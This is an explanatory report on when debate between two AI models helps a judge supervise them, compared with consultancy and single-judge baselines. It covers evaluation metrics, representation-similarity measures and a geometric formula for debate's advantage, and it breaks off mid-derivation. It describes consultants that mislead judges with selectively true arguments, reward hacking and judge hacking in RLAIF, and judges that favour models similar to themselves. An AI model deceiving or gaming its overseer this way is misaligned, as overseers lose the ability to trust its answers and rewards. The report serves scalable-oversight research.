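# When does debate between two AI models give a judge an advantage over a single model?

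## Debate, the single-model alternatives, and what counts as an advantage

AI debate is a method for supervising AI models on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. Debate is one proposal for *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever gives the feedback.

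Such proposals are needed because of how developers train models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed the method, sorts tasks by whether people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still judge the result. They cannot even judge the hardest tasks, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken, and then somebody has to point out that mistake. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until the remaining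 point of dispute is small enough for a human to check.

In the game described in the 2018 proposal, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. Debate is needed during training, but afterwards the agent can answer without it.

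The authors illustrate it with a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never hears everything relevant to the choice. The judge follows one line of argument, picked by two agents who were each looking for the other's weakest point. If false claims reliably lose such exchanges, honesty becomes the winning strategy. The whole scheme therefore rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat the truth of that claim as an empirical matter that may vary from one setting to another. (Their complexity-theory analogy, in which a limited judge can settle far harder problems with debate than without it, takes the claim for granted by assuming optimal play.)

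The proposal does not require two different models. Irving and colleagues want the debaters roughly matched in strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute. They note that an easy way to match them is to give both the same weights (the parameters learned in training), so that the model plays against itself. They also consider letting each debater read the other's internal activations. They expect the judge to benefit because the debaters have opposed incentives. The proposal leaves open whether opposed incentives are enough or whether the second model must also know something that the first does not.

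### One question through each protocol

Suppose a judge has to decide whether 2,047 is prime, and can multiply but has no time to search for factors. The number is not prime, because 23 × 89 = 2,047.

Working alone, the judge notices that 2,047 is 2¹¹ − 1, recalls that 3, 7, 31 and 127 have the same form and are all prime, and answers "prime".

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. One model, the consultant, argues for an answer chosen by coin flip, and the judge can question it. Suppose the question is whether 2,047 is prime or composite. If the consultant must defend "composite", it gives the factors 23 × 89, and the judge can confirm the answer by multiplying. If it must defend "prime", it cites the pattern of earlier primes and adds that no prime up to 19 divides 2,047, without mentioning that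 23 does. Its statements are all true, but they lead the judge to the wrong answer.

In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it has found the factors and has no incentive to hide them, it defends "composite". It defends "prime", with the same misleading argument as before, if it has made a mistake or expects the judge to prefer that answer.

In *debate with assigned sides*, one debater must argue that 2,047 is prime and the other that it is composite. The first lists the small primes that don't divide 2,047, and the second shows that it equals 23 × 89. The judge sees this decisive fact whichever debater is more eloquent, as long as the second debater can find it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also examines *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway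 and its opponent must argue for the other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of proposer-critic debate in which a proposer works out its own answer and argues for it. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on whether the proposer's answer is correct. Neither model has to defend a claim it thinks is false, and both can win. For a composite number with 23 as a factor, a good critic objects to the answer "prime" by citing that factor, but agrees with the answer "composite".

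*RLAIF.* Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model as the judge and turns its verdict into a training reward. In the plain form, the judge reads only the answer. If it accepts "no small prime divides it" as a proof, training will produce more arguments of that kind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares this form with one in which a critic speaks before the judge votes. The judge is sampled eight times, and if six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator (the paper's name for the proposer) earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Unlike the critic in the previous protocol, this one gains only from votes that reject the answer, so it always has an incentive to attack.

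Some researchers use "debate" to mean several models discussing a question and then voting. That procedure has no judge to help, so this report calls it multi-agent discussion.

### How the baseline sets the size of the advantage

Debate's advantage is the difference between how well a judge does with debate and how well the judge does with a single model, and most of the disagreement has been about the single-model baseline. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model actively deceives the person who rates it. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the true or the false answer, which also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, where one side is always true and the other false. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges would read as much text per round in both conditions.

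Some invented numbers show what the coin flip does. Say a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time when it argues for the truth and 60% of the time when it argues for a falsehood. Given a debate, the same judge picks the right answer on 80% of questions. With assigned answers, the judge's accuracy under consultancy is

½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.65,

and debate leads by 15 percentage points. Now let the consultant choose. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that their consultant model chose correctly on 84% of text questions for which it had no source article. With that figure the judge's accuracy becomes

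0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.82,

and debate is 2 points behind. The judge is no wiser than before and the debates are the same debates. At these rates of belief, debate beats open consultancy only if the consultant chooses correctly less than 80% of the time.

The second calculation slightly overstates the judge's accuracy under open consultancy, because it assumes that judges catch freely chosen errors as often as assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges catch freely chosen errors less often, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If the judge catches 30% of these errors instead of 40%, accuracy under open consultancy falls to about 80%, matching debate. If the consultant deceptively picked the wrong answer every time, the judge's accuracy at the original rates would be 40%, half of what debate achieves.

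Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that debate should have to beat open consultancy. This method is close to what RLHF already does and simpler than debate, and he thinks it can work even with a scheming model, as long as training makes the model as convincing as possible. If the best case for the true answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the false one, the model gets more reward by arguing for the true answer. He adds that assigning sides can discourage honest work, because a debater told to defend one answer has no reason to start a long calculation that may support the other.

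Akbir Khan, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, disputed the premise, arguing that a non-expert who hears only one side may find a false argument as convincing as a true one. He says he can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw either alone might accept it. Debate makes the judge compare them. His objection seems right for questions where the truth has no short, checkable proof, and weaker for questions like the factors of 2,047, where such a proof exists. One of the researchers who had used the 50/50 rule replied under Roger's post that supervisors would want to concentrate on the cases where a model errs, which pushes the odds back towards even.

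Consultancy with random assignment measures how well a judge resists an expert who is often lying. With free choice, it measures how well a judge does with a particular model as it behaves now, and current models mostly try to answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) themselves call the random (50/50) version a weak baseline, and Elasky and colleagues chose the free-choice version, open consultancy, because it does not handicap the single model by forcing it to defend falsehoods. The older, random version is still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has a single expert argue for one candidate answer as its stand-in for RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but correctly limits debate's lead to comparisons with consultants who must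 defend the wrong answer half the time.

A judge working alone is an easy baseline to beat when the debaters hold a document that the judge cannot see, since almost any protocol that passes on some of the document will help. When the judge and debaters see the same material, the judge alone is harder to beat, and debate has had mixed results against it. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a separate case for each answer, from consultants who never reply to each other. This is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because the judge already hears both sides, so any advantage for debate must come from the debaters' exchange. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges come to agree with AI advice, reports that the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it the strongest of their baselines.

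### Yardsticks for the judge

The choice of measure can reverse a result even when the baseline stays the same. Suppose the invented example covers 1,000 questions, on which a model proposes 840 right answers and 160 wrong ones. Under open consultancy, the judge accepts 756 of the right answers and rejects 64 of the wrong ones. Under debate, the judge accepts 704 of the right answers and rejects 96 of the wrong ones, which gives the 80% accuracy. The debate figures imitate a pattern that Kenton and colleagues (2024) observed, in which debate slightly lowers the judge's accuracy when the stronger model is right and greatly raises it when that model is wrong. The example also includes a judge who accepts every answer.

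| | Accepts, of 840 right | Rejects, of 160 wrong | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 840 | 0 | 84% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Open consultancy | 756 | 64 | 82% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Debate | 704 | 96 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The judge who does no judging ranks first on judge accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. That judge ranks last on the other two measures, and debate ranks first.

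*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for two classes of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect". For each class, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the answers that the judge rightly puts in the class, FP those it wrongly puts there, and FN those it wrongly leaves out. The 160 wrong answers therefore count as much as the 840 right ones. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, and a judge who does so scores well on accuracy whenever most proposals are right. They also point out that accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

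The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four combinations of truth and verdict at once:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. (For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which statisticians conventionally set to 0.) Kenton and colleagues (2026) track this score through training because it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh.

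These measures all grade the judge, but when its verdicts are used to train a model, one can grade the trained model instead. Kenton and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but withheld from the judge. On problems outside the training set, plain RLAIF reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, debate training, which adds a critic, reached 74.7%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and training on the true answers, but that is only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after the peak, when accuracy held up with debate and declined without it. This difference matters because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

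### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) raises a more basic objection to judge accuracy as a measure. It describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give the judge an accuracy above 90% with no oversight. That accuracy depends entirely on the model choosing to defend correct answers, and would be lost if the model stopped doing so.

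Their alternative is the *agent score difference* (ASD), which measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that answer. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. With natural logarithms, the ASD is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29.

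In that example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the consultant is truthful and 0.4 when it lies. If the consultant lies half the time, the average is 0.6. The average can fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending only on how often the consultant lies. The ASD stays at 0.29 throughout, because it describes the incentive the protocol creates and doesn't depend on how the consultant responds. This is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that judge accuracy is misleading for consultancy. An experimenter who assigns the consultant's answers at random, or lets a well-behaved model choose them, has already decided much of the result.

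This difficulty mostly disappears in debate. If identical debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their sides leaves the judge with the same transcript, so p(false) must equal 1 − p(true). A judge who gives the true answer 0.8 after such a debate gives the false answer 0.2, and the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. That is nearly five times the consultancy figure, even though the judge believes the truthful side equally in both.

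In a small trial on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant of the score equal to twice the difference between p(true) and p(false). Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate therefore led consultancy by about 1 point and the judge alone by less than 0.2. The measure relies on current models, prompted to defend a falsehood, to imitate how a really deceptive model would argue, a weakness its creators acknowledge. An average over questions can also hide the rare case in which lying is highly advantageous.

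### Three gaps

Whether a second model helps depends on several differences between the parties, and experiments often change more than one at a time.

Debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues had in mind agents that think better than the judge, but such agents were hard to find, so they suggested experiments with agents that merely know more. Michael and colleagues followed that plan with debaters who had read a story the judge had not. When the gap is in reasoning, everyone can see the problem, but the judge may still fail to solve it. This gap can also be smaller than the models' general abilities suggest. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

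A debater's reward is the judge's verdict, which is only a proxy for the truth, so a debater can win without being right when the judge makes an error. In the plain RLAIF runs of Kenton and colleagues (2026), the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy in mathematics and the judge's MCC fell. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking. A second debater may expose such tricks or learn its own.

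*The gap between the two debaters* can be in strength, in knowledge, or in both. Irving and colleagues ask for debaters matched in strength, so that neither can get away with a lie. Equally strong debaters can still know different things. For example, models from two developers might each solve 70% of a set of problems but fail on different ones. Two copies of one model will tend to fail on the same problems, and then neither can supply the fact that would correct the other.

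## How the overlap between two models is measured

Two models can differ in how they encode information internally, in what they know, and in which questions they get wrong. Measuring one of these differences is not enough to determine the others.

Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into a vector of *activations*, often several thousand numbers long. The model's *representation* of a set of texts is the arrangement of these vectors, meaning which texts lie close together and which directions separate them. Two models have different representations when these arrangements differ. Knowledge is harder to observe, so researchers infer it from activations or answers. Errors are the easiest to record because this requires only questions with known answers.

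*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their answers, which works across model families and for models whose weights are secret. It also cites an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so similar mistakes can be used as evidence of similar mechanisms.

The substitution is imperfect because a model can encode an answer that it doesn't give, so two models could encode much the same knowledge and still make different errors. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, to pick the right option using a model's activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 58.8% correctly, while the probe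 reached about 80%. On science questions from the MMLU benchmark, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. The probe was trained on the right answers, so some of its lead may come from what it learned in training rather than from what the model encodes.

### Subspaces and principal angles

The formula for debate's advantage in the next section describes the difference between two models by the angles between their representation subspaces.

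A *subspace* is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. Adding two vectors in a subspace, or scaling one, gives another vector in it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are unit vectors along the three axes of ordinary space, then span{e₁, e₂}, the set of all combinations of e₁ and e₂, is the horizontal plane.

The *orthogonal projection* of a vector w onto a subspace V, written Π_V w, is the point of V closest to w. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_k that span V, it equals

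Π_V w = ⟨w, b₁⟩b₁ + … + ⟨w, b_k⟩b_k,

where ⟨w, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Take w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Its projection onto span{e₁, e₂} is (0.6, 0, 0), with length 0.6. Its projection onto span{e₁, e₃} is w itself, with length 1. The length of the projection shows how much of w a subspace captures.

Two lines in a plane make a single angle. If one runs along (1, 0) and the other along (0.5, 0.866), the inner product of these unit vectors is 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. Larger subspaces need several *principal angles*. One starts by finding the unit vector u₁ in the first subspace and the unit vector v₁ in the second that lie closest together, and the angle between them is θ₁. The search then continues among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen:

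cos θᵢ = max ⟨u, v⟩, for unit vectors u in V_A and v in V_B, with u ⊥ u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁ and v ⊥ v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁.

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k such angles. For span{e₁, e₂} and span{e₁, e₃}, both planes contain e₁, so the smallest angle is 0°. What remains is e₂ in one plane and e₃ in the other, and these are perpendicular, so the other angle is 90°. A computer gets the same result from the table of inner products between the two sets of axes,

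| | e₁ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 0 |

The singular values of this table are 1 and 0, and they are the cosines of the principal angles.

Researchers often condense the angles into one number. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses the average squared cosine, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The two planes above score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the two lines score 0.25. In high dimensions, these scores are best compared with the score expected for random subspaces. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected score of 4/4,096, or about 0.001, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 88°. A near-right angle between two small subspaces may therefore be due to chance.

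The result also depends on which directions the researcher keeps. Activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so a subspace that included all those directions would fill the whole space, and every angle between two such subspaces would be 0°. Sharma and colleagues keep only the two strongest directions for each behaviour they study, such as refusing a particular kind of harmful request. They compare behaviours inside one model, so they don't need to match two models' coordinates. Most pairs of refusal categories still overlapped heavily until the researchers removed the directions tied to the model's choice between complying and refusing, after which the overlaps ranged from low to high. Overlap also didn't reliably predict how strongly suppressing one behaviour would change another, and some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other.

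### Centered kernel alignment, and models with different coordinates

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two networks without matching their coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Both networks receive the same n inputs. For each network, one builds an n × n table of inner products showing how similar the network's vectors are for every pair of inputs, and CKA compares the two tables. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, the linear version is

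CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. So CKA is also based on an angle, but one between patterns of similarity instead of between subspaces.

The principal angle and CKA can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models represent four statements: a true one about chemistry, a true one about law, a false one about chemistry and a false one about law. Model A sorts them by truth, giving the true statements 1 and the false ones −1 along the axis e₁. Model B sorts them by topic, giving the chemistry statements 1 and the law statements −1 along the same axis. Because the axis is the same, the principal angle is 0°, which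 would suggest complete overlap. But the CKA is 0, because the products of the two models' values sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If model B instead sorts by truth as A does, but along e₂, the angle becomes 90° and the CKA becomes 1.

Park and colleagues applied both measures to the same subspaces in real models. One came from the probe for the right answer and the other from a probe for the answer the model would actually give. In later layers the mean principal angle rose to nearly 90°, close to the 88.7° of random subspaces. CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, well above the random level of at most 0.2. Judged by the angles alone, the two signals would seem almost unrelated.

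Principal angles are defined only between subspaces of the same space. Two models with different architectures may have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other's. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) assumes a shared map that places both models' outputs in a common space. Without such a map, a researcher must first align the two spaces, for instance by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

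The alignment can change the angles being measured. In the earlier example of two lines at 60°, an alignment that can rotate one model's space freely could turn one line onto the other, reducing the angle to zero. An alignment that instead shrinks the vertical axis to a tenth would move the line along (0.5, 0.866) to (0.5, 0.087), reducing the angle to about 10°. The angles also depend on the inputs used to fit the map. Young accepts that the angles partly reflect the alignment method and leaves open how much they reflect the models themselves. (He lists CKA as an alignment method, but it gives only a similarity score, not the map needed to calculate angles.) The assumption of a shared space is most plausible, as Young says, for models fine-tuned from the same base model, since they start with the same coordinates.

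*Canonical correlation analysis*, an older statistical method, avoids the problem by computing principal angles in a different space. It treats each neuron as a vector with one entry per input, so two networks shown the same inputs share a space. But it fails for wide networks, because it is unaffected by invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such score cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, each network's neurons will generally span the whole space of inputs, and all the angles will be 0°. CKA avoids this limitation because it is unaffected only by rotations and uniform changes of scale.

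Another option is to encode both models' answers with a separate model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this for a baseline comparison, using one small sentence encoder to turn every response into a vector. The vectors can be compared even when the models have different architectures, but the comparison depends on which differences between answers the encoder captures.

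### Error consistency and CAPA

Comparing errors needs no shared coordinates, but it does need a correction for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% without having anything in common. At 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues developed for image classifiers, removes this chance agreement:

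k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = acc₁ · acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and acc₁ and acc₂ are their accuracies. A score of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions, 0 means they overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means they overlap less than that.

Goel and colleagues see two weaknesses in this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their own measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), keeps the form of the equation and changes both terms. For multiple-choice questions,

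κ_p = (c_obs^p − c_exp^p) / (1 − c_exp^p).

The observed agreement, c_obs^p, is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. It is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance agreement, for questions with m options each, is

c_exp^p = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1),

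where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. This assumes that an unrelated model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on the option they choose. Chance agreement is then 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 for error consistency and 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52 for CAPA.

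| How the 30 errors of each model fall | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | At least one right | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated | 49 | 9 | 3 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| No question in common | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

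Both models are 70% accurate in every row, but the number of questions that at least one of them answers correctly ranges from 70 to 100. In a debate over these questions, a judge who always sided with the better-informed model could get at most that number right. CAPA also differs between the top two rows, which matters because when two models give different wrong answers, the judge can at least see that they disagree.

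Because CAPA is calculated from probabilities, two identical models can have a CAPA of 0. For example, if two copies of a model give the right option a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, their observed agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, which is exactly the chance level. A low score can therefore reflect shared uncertainty as well as real difference.

### Similar judges, different teachers and shared mistakes

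Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study what happens when one model supervises another, beginning with models as judges. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 domains, and put each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of r = 0.84.

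Much of that correlation could come from accuracy, since a better model deserves higher marks and also tends to resemble a capable judge. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of the model's accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, and all were statistically significant. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 51%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related bias and explain how it arises. A judge that relies on its own answers accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when its own answer is wrong.

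Goel and colleagues also studied *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a larger model learns from labels supplied by a smaller one. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisor (r = −0.85). After controlling for the gap in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained significant, so most of the raw relationship seems to come from differences in accuracy.

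Before training, the students averaged 75.1%, and their supervisors, fine-tuned for the task, scored 4.1 points higher. The students gained 7.4 points from training on the supervisors' labels. To see where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the students on the true answers and compared the results question by question. The student trained on the supervisor's labels scored 71.9% on questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on true answers got right, so it must have drawn on what it already knew. It scored 42.2% on questions where the reverse was true, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

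The trend in errors comes from the answers of 130 models to MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, another set of difficult tasks. The models were sorted into five bands by accuracy, and each was compared only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models had higher CAPA. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the pattern. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

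None of these results comes from a debate. The judges read single answers that no opponent had criticised, the students learned from labels without any argument, and the 130 models never interacted. Goel and colleagues name debate as a subject for future work, because CAPA as they used it needs multiple-choice questions. They also say their evidence is correlational, since nobody yet knows how to make one model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

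### Are models converging?

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that models are converging on the same errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On the Hugging Face data, however, sharing an architecture or a developer raised agreement by 7 or 8 percentage points, several times the effect of a typical difference in one model's accuracy.

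Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Both of these studies date from 2025, so they don't directly cover the strongest models of late 2026. Newer results agree with them but cover narrower material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. All four models missed the same six questions, and they gave the wrong answers they shared with confidence. The sample is too small to carry much weight, and not every comparison was statistically significant. The paper also mentions flawed questions as a possible cause. Such questions would affect the larger studies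 too, because accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the benchmark marks wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best of its 15 models was right on 90.5% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fifteen models guessing independently on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure should be read with caution. Still, it shows that models that share most of their mistakes can differ on some questions, where one could correct another.

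Evidence about internal representations is more disputed. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks grow more alike as they scale, even when one handles images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent trend comes from the measures. CKA rises with network width even when the two networks' activations are unrelated. On 1,000 inputs, two networks whose activations are independent random noise score about 0.09 if each has 100 neurons and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

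Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the other's, and recalculating the score many times. They count only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum in the shuffled data. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

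Two replies appeared in the autumn of 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests agreement about which inputs are related separately from agreement about how far apart they lie, both locally and globally, in vision and language models. Agreement about which inputs are related remained after the correction at both scales, while agreement about distances was much weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, and concludes that global convergence "remains open".

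Young suggests that principal angles shrink as models converge, and that this explains why their errors are becoming more similar. The studies of errors don't establish this because they don't measure activations. The work on representations gives it only partial support, because principal angles depend on the exact directions a model uses, and two networks can have the same inputs as neighbours while using perpendicular directions, as in the example of the four statements about chemistry and law.

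## A formula for debate's advantage in terms of overlap

Earlier theories of debate treated the debaters as abstract players with a certain amount of computing power, without accounting for what each model had learned in training. Young's paper of March 2026 starts from that learning, representing each model by a subspace and scoring outputs along one direction. It then uses a short geometric argument to calculate how much the best available score rises when the second model's directions are added to the first's. The paper reports no experiments, so how well the formula applies to real debates depends on its premises.

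### The best score one model can reach

Let Y be a finite set of possible outputs, and let a map h turn each output y into a vector in a space that both models share. Model A's outputs occupy a k-dimensional subspace V_A, and model B's occupy another, V_B. (Any language model can in principle print any text, so V_A has to stand for what A can produce deliberately, from what it has learned.)

The judge scores outputs against a *constitution*, a written set of principles. Young assumes that the score is linear:

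K(y) = ⟨w, h(y)⟩, with ‖w‖ = 1.

The unit vector w is the preference direction. An output whose vector has length 1 scores 1 if that vector points along w and 0 if it is perpendicular to w.

In an invented example of the kind of pair Young has in mind, developers fine-tune two models from the same base, model A on medicine and model B on law. The axis e₁ stands for the general knowledge they share, e₂ for medicine and e₃ for law. Then V_A = span{e₁, e₂} and V_B = span{e₁, e₃}, and the principal angles between them are 0° and 90°. The judge wants advice on a hospital's consent form, and weights general knowledge, medicine and law by w = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

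To find A's best score, split w into its projection onto V_A and a remainder perpendicular to V_A. The remainder contributes nothing to the score of any output in V_A. The best output therefore points along the projection, and its score is the projection's length:

K_A = ‖Π_{V_A} w‖.

In the example, model A's projection is (2/3, 2/3, 0), so K_A = √(8/9), or about 0.943. Model B's projection is (2/3, 0, 1/3), so K_B is about 0.745.

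This step needs two conditions that Young does not state. Every output vector must have length 1, or a model could raise its score just by producing longer vectors. The outputs must also cover every direction in the subspace, so that one of them points along the projection. A finite set of outputs can only approximate this.

### What the second model adds

The pooled space V_A + V_B contains every sum of a vector from V_A and a vector from V_B. Young takes the best score that debate can reach to be the length of w's projection onto this larger space,

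K_AB = ‖Π_{V_A+V_B} w‖,

and defines the debate advantage as its lead over the better model alone:

Δ = K_AB − max(K_A, K_B).

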